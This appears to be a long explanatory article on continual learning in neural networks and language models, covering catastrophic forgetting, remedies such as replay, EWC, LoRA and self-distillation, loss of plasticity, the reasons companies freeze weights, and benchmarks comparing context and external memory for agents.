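Sutton argues more generally that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that produces nearly all neural networks, gives no reason to expect good generalisation. It reduces the penalty for errors on the training examples. If one setting of the weights encodes a general rule and another encodes memorised answers, but both have the same penalty, then the penalty doesn't favour the general rule.

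Baxter's formula gives a guarantee only when there are more examples in total than weights to learn, which leaves little room for solutions that fit by accident. Cheng and colleagues adjusted some 14 billion weights using 48,000 problems. A vast number of settings could fit so few problems, and the formula gives no guarantee about how the resulting model will do on anything else.

Sutton's view would be wrong if it meant that networks trained by gradient descent don't generalise. Training Qwen on mathematics raised its planning score by 12 points, although the model may already have had some of the knowledge. If he means only that nothing guarantees such gains, his view fits the measurements well, since the same training lowered Gemma's score on the same test by four points.

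Gradient descent favours some solutions over others, however. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, RL preserves how often the original model used each strategy relative to the others that survive training. If a model used algebra twice as often as geometry, and both worked equally well on every training problem, it would still use algebra twice as often afterwards. This helps if the strategies the model used most after pretraining suit the next task, and hurts if they don't.

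## Why neural networks overwrite what they have learned, and methods that reduce it

One task can help with another because both use the same weights, and for the same reason new training can destroy an old skill. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens:

output = w1 · x1 + w2 · x2

In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, so weights of (1, 1) solve it. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0, but the model answers 1. We then train the model on task B alone to minimize the squared error. The slope of the error is 2 · w1 for w1 and zero for w2, because task B multiplies w2 by 0. With a step size of 0.1, each step reduces w1 by a fifth, so w1 falls to about 0.11 after ten steps and approaches 0, while w2 stays at 1. The model has learned B, but its answer on A has fallen from 2 to 1.

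Any two weights that add up to 2 solve A, and any two with w1 = 0 solve B, so weights of (0, 2) would have solved both. The model forgot A because it learned the tasks one after the other, not because it lacked room. Training on B alone moves the model to the nearest weights that solve B, and B's data provides no signal to raise w2 as w1 falls.

McCloskey and Cohen described the effect in 1989 and called it "catastrophic interference". In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues wrote that many researchers thought it was inevitable, and set out to show that it isn't.

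### Three remedies for the two-weight model

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. After one step on B, w1 is 0.8 and the answer on A has dropped to 1.8. If training still includes A's example, its error now pushes both weights up. Task B lowers w1 more than A raises it, so w1 keeps falling while w2 rises, and the weights settle at (0, 2).

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for a long series of tasks, because the store of old examples grows with every task. For language models, a small sample seems to be enough. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of research on updating such models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that a mix with 5–15% old data consistently preserves general abilities when developers continue pretraining on new text, though the best share varies from case to case. If a company is no longer allowed to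 use the old data, the model can generate examples to rehearse on, but according to the survey, these are not yet faithful enough to the originals for open-ended writing.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, doesn't need the old examples once it has measured how much each weight mattered for the old task. It then adds a charge for moving the important ones:

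total penalty = B's penalty + (λ/2) · Σ over weights of ( F · (new weight − old weight)² )

F measures each weight's importance by how sharply the loss on task A rises when the weight changes, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally for A, so we can set F to 1 for each. With λ = 2, the total penalty is lowest at (0.5, 1), where the model answers 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B, both wrong. A different λ would move w1 closer to 0 or 1, but w2 would stay at 1 because the error on task B doesn't depend on w2 and the penalty keeps it at its old value, so EWC in this form never reaches (0, 2).

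The usual version misses the solution because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. A fuller version would also record how the weights work together. Its penalty for task A would be proportional to the square of the sum of the two changes, so lowering w1 by 1 while raising w2 by 1 would incur no penalty, and the model would reach (0, 2). But the fuller version needs a number for every pair of weights, or four numbers for this model and a billion billion for a model with a billion weights. The usual version keeps only one number per weight and relies on large networks having so many solutions that one for task B probably lies close to the old weights.

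EWC worked quite well in small experiments. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on a long series of new tasks, each made by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally protected the old tasks better but left the network too little freedom to learn the next one. With EWC, it learned the whole series with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning on new tasks.

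Kirkpatrick and colleagues also had a program learn ten Atari games in turn, with each game's score capped at 1, which meant human level. Without EWC, the total across the ten games stayed below 1, because the program never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned to play several. It also had a module to recognise which game it was playing, and a few weights of its own for each game.

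The third remedy is to separate fast memory from slow memory. Transformer describes how the brain is thought to do this. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons with little overlap, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually, more like an artificial network. In the two-weight model, a fast memory would store B's example at once and supply its answer, while the slow weights stayed at (1, 1). Later, the system would train the slow weights on examples of both tasks until they reached (0, 2).

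So this remedy also depends on replay, but the new skill is available immediately and the slow weights can be updated gradually. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the hippocampus replays recent activity in coordination with the rhythms of sleep, which helps move memories to the cortex. The brain may use something like EWC too. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, even while it learns other things. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which erasing these enlarged synapses also erased the skill.

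### Separate weights for separate tasks

Developers of language models rarely use EWC on its own. The survey by Chen and colleagues attributes this to the memory needed to store an importance score for every weight, and adds that in a very large network it may not be clear which weights are important. The memory argument seems weaker than it sounds, since Adam, a standard training method, already stores two extra numbers per weight.

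A more common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. In the two-weight example, the model could keep its weights of (1, 1), and the software could add an adapter of (−1, 0) only for task B. The model would then answer both tasks correctly without overwriting its original weights. But the software has to identify the task to decide whether to add the adapter. For a new input such as (2, 1), the model answers 3 without the adapter and 1 with it, and training on the two tasks doesn't determine which to use. The shared solution (0, 2) would answer 2.

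Chen and colleagues compared seven methods on T5-Large, an older and fairly small language model, using two series of language tasks, each in two orders. The table shows four of the methods, with scores averaged over the four runs. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best score to its final score.

| Method | How it works | Final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqLoRA | Trains on the tasks one after another with no protection | 26.2 | 40.1 |
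| EWC | Charges for moving important weights | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| O-LoRA | Gives each task its own adapter and keeps the adapters from interfering | 47.9 | 9.1 |
| LFPT5 | Uses prompts to tell the model which task it faces | 50.7 | 14.8 |

The separate adapters forgot least, but the prompt-based method had the best final score. Task order also had a large effect. On one series, SeqLoRA scored 34.5 in one order and 55.8 in the other. Chen and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently, and that a method can score well just by keeping tasks apart, in which case learning a new task never improves an old one. That is a defect for anyone who wants skills to reinforce each other, as they do in people.

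A related idea is to change only a few weights at a time. One method in the survey freezes the model and updates only a table of stored keys and values, so that a new fact affects only the entries it uses. According to the survey, sparse updates, which change few weights, generally cause less forgetting than dense ones. But they protect old skills only if those skills don't depend on the weights that change. In the two-weight model, training on B changed only one weight, but this still damaged A because A needed the same weight.

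### When a network stops learning

A network can also become less and less able to learn anything new, a separate failure called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested for it directly.

Researchers used labelled photographs of 1,000 kinds of object to train networks to tell apart one pair after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. For each pair, a network went through 1,200 pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 others. The pairs didn't get harder, and the test never covered earlier ones, so a falling score had to mean worse learning. Early on, the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels.

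In a second experiment, a larger network was trained to recognise five kinds of object in pictures, with five more added at a time until there were 100. It kept training on the old ones, so forgetting wasn't the issue. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, because it could build on its earlier training. Beyond 40 kinds, that training became a handicap, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

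The most dramatic failure came in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot was trained to walk forwards as efficiently as possible using PPO, a widely used training method. Its walking improved for about 3 million time steps, then got sharply worse. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although the task had not changed.

Many units in these networks had gone dormant. In a common type of network, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the slopes for its incoming weights are all zero, so gradient descent can't change those weights to make the unit active again. Other units had become nearly identical, which left the network with fewer distinct units to build new skills from.

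Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful unit with a new random one. They estimate a unit's usefulness by multiplying its output by the total size of its outgoing weights and averaging over time. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while one that never activates scores 0. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output, and the algorithm doesn't replace it for a while, to give it time to become useful. In the last layer of the 100-object network, which had 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

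This removed the loss of plasticity in both image experiments, and the robot kept improving when the researchers also added a mild pull on the weights towards zero. That pull was enough by itself in the experiment with pairs. Some popular techniques, including Adam, made the problem worse. Sutton's complaint about gradient descent is better supported here than it was for transfer, since the networks needed a source of random variation that gradient descent doesn't provide.

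It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues said a systematic study of such models would be unaffordable because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. In a simpler test with scrambled images of digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that most benchmarks for updating language models contain only 5 to 15 tasks. A model could do well on all of these benchmarks and still deteriorate over the thousands of updates that a system learning on the job would go through.

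### Why a model forgets less when it practises on its own answers

The mathematics models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment lost far more of their other abilities when they imitated worked solutions than when they learned by RL. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the reason in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method so they could compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. As RL improved the new skill, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Models trained by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, reached similar skill only by losing old abilities, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

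The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had changed the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ over answers of ( old probability × ln( old probability / new probability ) )

One of their experiments shows why the training method affects this number. A small network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose it sees a 4, so "4" and "8" are both correct answers. The probabilities below are invented.

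| Answer | Before training | After RL | After imitating a teacher who always says "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (right) | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| "8" (also right) | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| "7" (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

The network trained with RL and the one trained to imitate a teacher's answers are both correct 99% of the time. RL raised the probability of correct answers the network already gave, so most of its earlier behavior was kept. The teacher's answers were unrelated to that behavior, and imitating them changed the network much more.

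In the digit experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change accounted for 34–58%, depending on the measure. With the language models, the KL divergence still accounted for 71%. When the researchers trained the digit network by imitation, on labels chosen to change its answers as little as possible, it forgot even less than with RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original answers, not from RL itself.

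Another group had suggested that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues had a model answer chemistry questions and trained it only on the answers it got right. It forgot roughly as little as with ordinary RL. Training on another model's right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as plain imitation. The reduction in forgetting therefore comes from training the model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training.

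The two-weight model shows that the rule can't hold everywhere. Weights of (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same answer on task B, so any measurement on B alone puts them at the same distance from the original model, but only one pair has forgotten A. The rule is most useful where a task has many acceptable answers, as writing and reasoning tasks usually do. The researchers say they don't know why larger changes on the new task disrupt old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

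### A model that serves as its own teacher

RL needs a way to score answers, and often a company has only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains a model on its own answers without a score. The model is used in two roles. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is nearly the same model, but its context also contains an expert's answer to that question. For each token the student wrote, the training program compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. In effect, the model learns to do without an example what it can already do with one in its context.

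The method works only if the teacher is good. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without help. As the teacher, with an expert's answer in its context, it chose the right tool for all of them. The teacher's answers were also closer to the original model's than the answers of a model trained by imitation were (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26).

The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight model as percentages. "Old abilities" is the model's average score on six general tests, which was 65.5% before any of this training.

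| New skill | Score before | After imitation | Old abilities after imitation | After SDFT | Old abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical reasoning | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

The almost perfect averages hide some losses. After chemistry training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with imitation. In another test, a model learned all three skills in turn. With SDFT, it kept the earlier skills, but with imitation it lost each one soon after starting the next.

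SDFT also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The model scored 89% on questions about the disasters after SDFT, compared with 80% after imitating question-and-answer pairs and 9% after continued pretraining on the articles. On questions that depended only indirectly on the articles, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after imitation. The model had apparently connected the new facts with what it already knew.

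SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from its context. SDFT did worse than imitation on a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. The largest models may benefit most, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The student sometimes picked up odd habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. SDFT also had trouble with deeper changes, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it hadn't done so before.

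*iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT always pulls the student all the way to the teacher, which favours learning the new task over keeping the old ones. It proposes a version that lets the developer choose the strength of the pull. That makes sense if some forgetting is acceptable in exchange for faster learning, but the developer still has to decide how much forgetting to accept.

### Weights that change at different speeds

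These methods all train an existing kind of network more carefully. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues propose changing the network itself. They observe that in a standard language model, attention adapts to every token in the context but retains nothing afterwards, while the parts that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. They propose adding blocks that update at speeds between these extremes. One might change every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and a third every million. The fast blocks would adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slower ones would retain knowledge for longer, so a fast block could partly recover what it had lost from a slower one.

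Their model, Hope, combines such blocks with a part that learns how to update itself. They tested it on learning new languages, adding new categories one after another, and answering questions about unfamiliar text. According to Transformer, Hope beat standard models on several benchmarks, but it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, and nobody had tested whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that the idea wasn't new and that it was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Behrouz himself doubted that it would be enough.

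A part that rewrites its own learning rule can also become unstable. In Hope, five linked memories determine what the part stores, how it stores it, how fast it learns and how much it keeps. An error in one can therefore affect the others. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapted this part for images and had to limit the size of each step to make its updates stable.

Google's earlier design, Titans, uses test-time training, in which some weights keep changing while the model is in use. A small memory module runs beside a frozen main model and adjusts its own weights when its input differs from what it predicted. If a contract suddenly switches from euros to dollars, the module's prediction is badly wrong, the slopes are steep, and the update is large. A tenth repetition of a standard clause hardly changes the weights. This design protects the main model from forgetting because its weights stay fixed.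 The module can still forget, and what it learns lasts only if the operator keeps its new weights after the session. *VisionHOPE* describes the purpose of Titans as retaining information over long contexts, which is a more modest goal than learning a job.

### Why companies still freeze the weights

Even if continual training caused no forgetting, companies would still have reasons to keep their models fixed, and the simplest is cost. A provider normally runs many users' requests through one copy of the weights at once. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, so separate copies for a million users would take up a million terabytes. Adapters are much smaller. Transformer says that one needs only as much memory as a short iPhone video, and at 100 megabytes each, a million would fit in 100 terabytes. But it doubts that such small additions can teach a model a very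 different skill, comparing them to sticky notes that would have to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

A single model that learned from all users would avoid the storage problem but create a privacy problem. A model that had learned from one patient's letter to her doctor might repeat parts of it to somebody else. The company could delete the letter from its records, but its influence would remain in the weights, mixed with everything else the model had learned. Replay makes privacy harder to protect, because the company has to keep old data to train on it again. Chen and colleagues note that data-protection rules increasingly restrict keeping such data.

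A shared model would also learn from people who want to corrupt it. Transformer predicts that even well-meaning users would make a model forget its initial training if they contributed enough updates. The chemistry experiment showed this on a small scale, when imitating correct answers to chemistry questions halved the model's score for following instructions. That score measures things like the format of an answer rather than safety, but a model also learns in training to refuse to help with crimes, and it could lose that too. Chen and colleagues distinguish this kind of loss from a conflict between old and new standards, as when users in one country prefer answers that the developer's earlier rules forbid. Methods that reduce forgetting can't resolve such a conflict, because someone has to decide which standard should apply.

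At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning after release, all the earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Developers could test again after each update, but the timing matters because a model's performance can drop at the start of continued pretraining and recover later, an effect called the stability gap. If several parts of a model learn at once, as in Hope, it may also be hard to tell which part caused a failure. Liu warned that such systems can get "really hard to control".

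A company could use the KL divergence as a quick check and repeat the full tests only when the model's answers had changed a lot. But a check on task B alone would miss the change in the two-weight model, so the company would also have to monitor old tasks, including rare and dangerous requests. A company that updates one shared model every month can run all its tests before each release and go back to the previous version if something is wrong. Testers would have no single model to examine if the model changed after every conversation or if each user had her own version.

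## Whether context and external memory can replace learning in the weights

A company could avoid many of these problems by keeping the weights fixed and storing what a model learns as text outside them. Each customer's notes would stay separate, and people could read them and delete any that were wrong. Testers would still have one set of weights to examine, though the model's behaviour would depend partly on its notes.

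Optimists think context and external memory may be enough, because models can already pick up a new notation or navigate an unfamiliar codebase after one reading. A longer context and searchable notes might therefore cover most of what people learn on the job. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find irresistible, and expects larger systems to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually.

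Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In these quotations, both from a January 2026 article in Transformer, neither of them specifies whether the solution would be in the context or in the weights.

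*CLIN* (2023) showed that a model with frozen weights can improve by keeping notes. Its agent carried out simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, and updated a written memory after each attempt. When it repeated a task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes. On new tasks, its old notes raised its initial score by 13 points, and updating them added another 7.

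### How experience gets into the context

When a language model reads a token, it computes and stores two lists of numbers for it. The key works like a label, and the value works like the content filed under that label. For each new token, the model scores how well the earlier keys match and mixes the values in proportion to:

share of one token = e^(its score) / Σ over all earlier tokens of e^(their scores)

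If one earlier token is relevant and scores 10 while all the others score 0, the relevant token gets 96% of the total attention weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 2% among a million. Real models run many such lookups in parallel and can learn larger gaps between scores, but they can still miss a fact in a long context.

Context windows are also short compared with a working life. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could hold 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels, which is about as much as a person hears and reads in two months.

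The model can write notes summarising what it has learned, which the software puts into later contexts. A note can contain only what the model noticed and could put into words. For example, the note "Take the caramel off the heat when it is dark enough" is little help to a cook who has never seen the right colour.

Retrieval lets a system store far more than fits in its context. The system typically turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current request, and inserts the closest matches into the context. This fails when the useful passage doesn't resemble the request. If someone asks whether an order can go out on Friday, the system may not find a note saying that the warehouse closes for stocktaking at the end of the month.

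Context compaction replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, do this automatically. The model has to choose what to drop before it is clear what later steps will need, and the losses add up. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

### Six sequences with something to discover

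*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model gains from experience stored in these ways. It contains 301 tasks in six sequences. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a model can't know from pretraining but can discover while working through the tasks. Two or three experts checked that each sequence was realistic and learnable.

| Sequence | Tasks | What experience can reveal | What earns reward |
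|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
| Fixing bugs in two code repositories | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | Fixing the bug in few steps |
| Predicting survival from an invented disease | 20 | Which patient traits matter across five differently coded studies | Doing better than the study's overall average |
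| Answering questions from a database | 40 | What the obscure table and column names mean | Answering correctly after few queries |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed strategy of each type of opponent | Winning chips |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast sales of each kind of product grow in each city | Accurate five-year forecasts |

For example, the database lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. After 20 questions, the researchers change the database, so some of what the model has learned is no longer true.

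Each system does a sequence of tasks with its memory intact, and does the same tasks again with no memory of the others. The gain is the reward with memory minus the reward without it. For a correct answer about the database, the reward is 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries the system used. A wrong answer earns nothing. If a system answers correctly after three queries with memory and nine without, it earns 0.8 and 0.4, a gain of 0.4.

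To compare sequences, the researchers divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.053 over the 40 questions with memory, a gain of 13.853. It must therefore have earned 8.200 without memory. The averages per question are 0.551 and 0.205, and the maximum is 1:

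(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 0.436

So memory gave it 43.6% of the possible improvement. No other system did as well on this sequence.

### Keeping everything against choosing what to keep

The table shows the normalised gain averaged over the six sequences, as a percentage. The last column gives the recalculated scores for the same systems from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, as of 25 November 2026. "Everything in context" means the model keeps the full history for as long as it fits. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it goes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons.

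| Memory | Model | Cost per run | Gain in the paper | Gain in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $30 | 25.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $39 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | $18 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| Everything in context | GPT-5.4 | $18 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Everything in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | $50 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $32 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
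| Everything in context | Gemini 3 Flash | $8 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | $27 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $13 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | $63 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | $14 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Everything in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $15 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

Dedicated memory systems had no consistent advantage over keeping everything in context, but the results for gain don't support Asawa and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the full context beats these systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full context's gain in the paper and exceeded it in November, though the full context still earned more total reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a higher gain than the full context. The margins of error are also wide, at 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with the full context. ACE cost more than three times as much as the full context with the same model and learned less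 than half as much.

The full context had an advantage here because the sequences were short. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last much longer. Over a year of work, most of the history would not fit in the context window, and the system would have to choose what to keep.

Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. This fraction doesn't compare the system with a person, because the maximum for the bug fixes is set as if a system could solve every one in a single step, which no amount of experience would make possible. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the sequences.

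### When memory makes things worse

At poker, five of the 12 systems did worse with memory than without, and the notepad did the most harm. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands with no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 when it used its notes. It won 340 with the full history in context. The model could evidently learn from its experience, but its summary of that experience misled it.

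In the sales sequence, one system gave its latest result too much weight. It concluded that its sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next result, it concluded that its forecast had been too low, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The growth rates in this sequence never change, so the system should have combined all its observations.

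Another system failed to use its notes. It had to predict survival for 36 groups of patients, and the current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had included those variables, and the system's notes contained relevant material. But it treated the 28 groups as part of another study and predicted the same survival figures for all of them.

A system can also have high gain and still perform poorly. In the survival sequence, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of any system because its predictions without notes were far worse. Even with notes, its predictions were worse than predicting the study's average for every group.

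Asawa and colleagues also measured retention and adaptation separately. Retention is the gain on the first task after conditions change, when a system has only older experience to rely on, and adaptation is the gain on the tasks that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with its full history retained almost nothing across changes, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. These retention scores are based on few observations. In the 90 radio scans, for example, conditions change only twice.

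The order of the tasks affects what such tests can detect. For *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences in which solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, and compared them with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee this. The built sequences showed more clearly which memory designs helped an agent adapt, whereas results on the ordinary ones hardly differed between good and bad designs. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. A company that wants to know whether memory will help its own agents therefore needs to know how much its tasks have in common.

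Some of the harm comes from applying a lesson to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds and saved instructions that had passed a test. Retrieving an instruction only for the family of tasks it came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Over 27 further sequences, this method beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and a single shared memory by 0.063, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no learning. But restricting each lesson to its own family prevents useful transfer between families along with the harmful kind.

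### Which changes call for new weights

The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues didn't include any system that changes its weights, so it can't show whether such a system would have done better. Harrington and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They tested eight methods under four kinds of change, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two of the methods change only text. One rewrites the model's instructions, and the other keeps an ACE playbook.

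| What changes | Test | Instructions or playbook | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Software tools, then finance, then biology | Learned finance quickly, then lost most of it during biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Individual facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts but got worse on unchanged ones | RL learned some new facts without this loss |
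| A slow trend | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015–2020 | Got worse at predicting future years | Self-distillation got better at it, while RL got worse |
| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | Raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Imitating a stronger agent raised it from 0% to 40.0% |

Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change need different methods, and that changing text alone is not enough in most of these cases. The playbook and imitation both helped on the email chains, but the researchers tested the playbook on a model with 32 billion weights and imitation on the smaller one, so the results aren't directly comparable.

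The finance result is less damaging to text-based memory than it seems. Weights can hold only one state at a time, but a company can store its finance and biology instructions in separate files and lose neither, which is essentially what task-specific memory does. The harder test is whether the system can select the right file, and whether learning finance makes it quicker at biology.

The evidence on facts is weak. Many of the Wikipedia changes were only reformatting, so Harrington and colleagues filtered these out and repeated the test. Most methods then neither learned the new facts nor damaged the old ones. Two methods that train the weights on the model's own attempts did slightly better, scoring about 0.22 on the last month's changes against 0.17 for the untrained model. The comparison also left out retrieval, the obvious way to handle a changed fact, since a model that can look up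 a town's current mayor doesn't need to have learned the name.

The result on share prices is uncertain too. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, but each year had only 50 test filings. If the final score comes from a single year, chance alone could easily move it by seven points.

Larger models should also benefit more from notes, as they did from self-distillation. Results for a model with 8 billion weights may therefore be weak evidence about the largest models.

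### The forecast for 2026

Douglas's forecast has partly come true, if "satisfying" is read leniently. Agents that keep notes improve with experience, and the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the field as moving from updating weights towards adapting the whole system, including its memory and skill libraries. Companies also update weights more often than before. Cursor, which makes coding software, has retrained its Composer model on data from customers' use as often as every five hours.

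*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that what an agent gains from experience survive delays and interference, change when the world changes, and help with tasks unlike those it remembers. A fair test must also show that the agent's improvement didn't come only from more context or computing time. Bing Liu goes further, telling the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

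As of early December 2026, no published result shows a system meeting either standard. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains with 100 linked tasks each, found that working through tasks in order generally helps, but that the benefit varies greatly between models and domains. As recently as November, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) proposed a way to measure whether machine-learning research agents get better from one project to the next.

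The forecast looks unfulfilled by any strict standard, but nobody has run this test on the newest models, which could do better than the published results suggest. The 12 systems on Snorkel AI's leaderboard all use models from April 2026 or earlier, although the site lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on other benchmarks.

### Whether text can build a new skill

Some sceptics argue that better memory systems may not be enough, because a frozen model can only recombine the concepts it acquired in training. A text can define a new concept in terms of familiar ones, but the model has to work from the definition every time. Similarly, a chess player who has only read the rules can work out that a knight is attacking two pieces at once. After a thousand games, she sees it immediately and can focus on planning further ahead.

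The problem gets worse when new concepts depend on other new concepts. If each concept is defined by three simpler ones, a concept five levels above what the model already knows expands into 3⁵ = 243 familiar ones. Training could let the model recognise the concepts at each level directly. Byrnes has argued on similar grounds that open-ended scientific progress over long periods might be impossible without changing the weights.

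*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short personal essay with no measurements, distinguishes a model's knowledge of its current situation, which exists only in its context, from its general understanding of the world, which is in its weights. People constantly turn knowledge of their situation into general understanding, and can still recall important events in detail. The essay predicts that monthly retraining on successful coding sessions would produce very strong coding agents, but not ones that could take over whole jobs.

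A system with fixed weights may still be able to learn. A computer's processor never changes, yet with enough memory it can run any program, including one that learns. In principle, a frozen model could use its notes as this kind of memory. Pretraining has also given models a huge stock of concepts, so most jobs may require only one or two new levels of concepts on top of these. That is probably true of learning a company's codebase, though a new branch of mathematics might require dozens.

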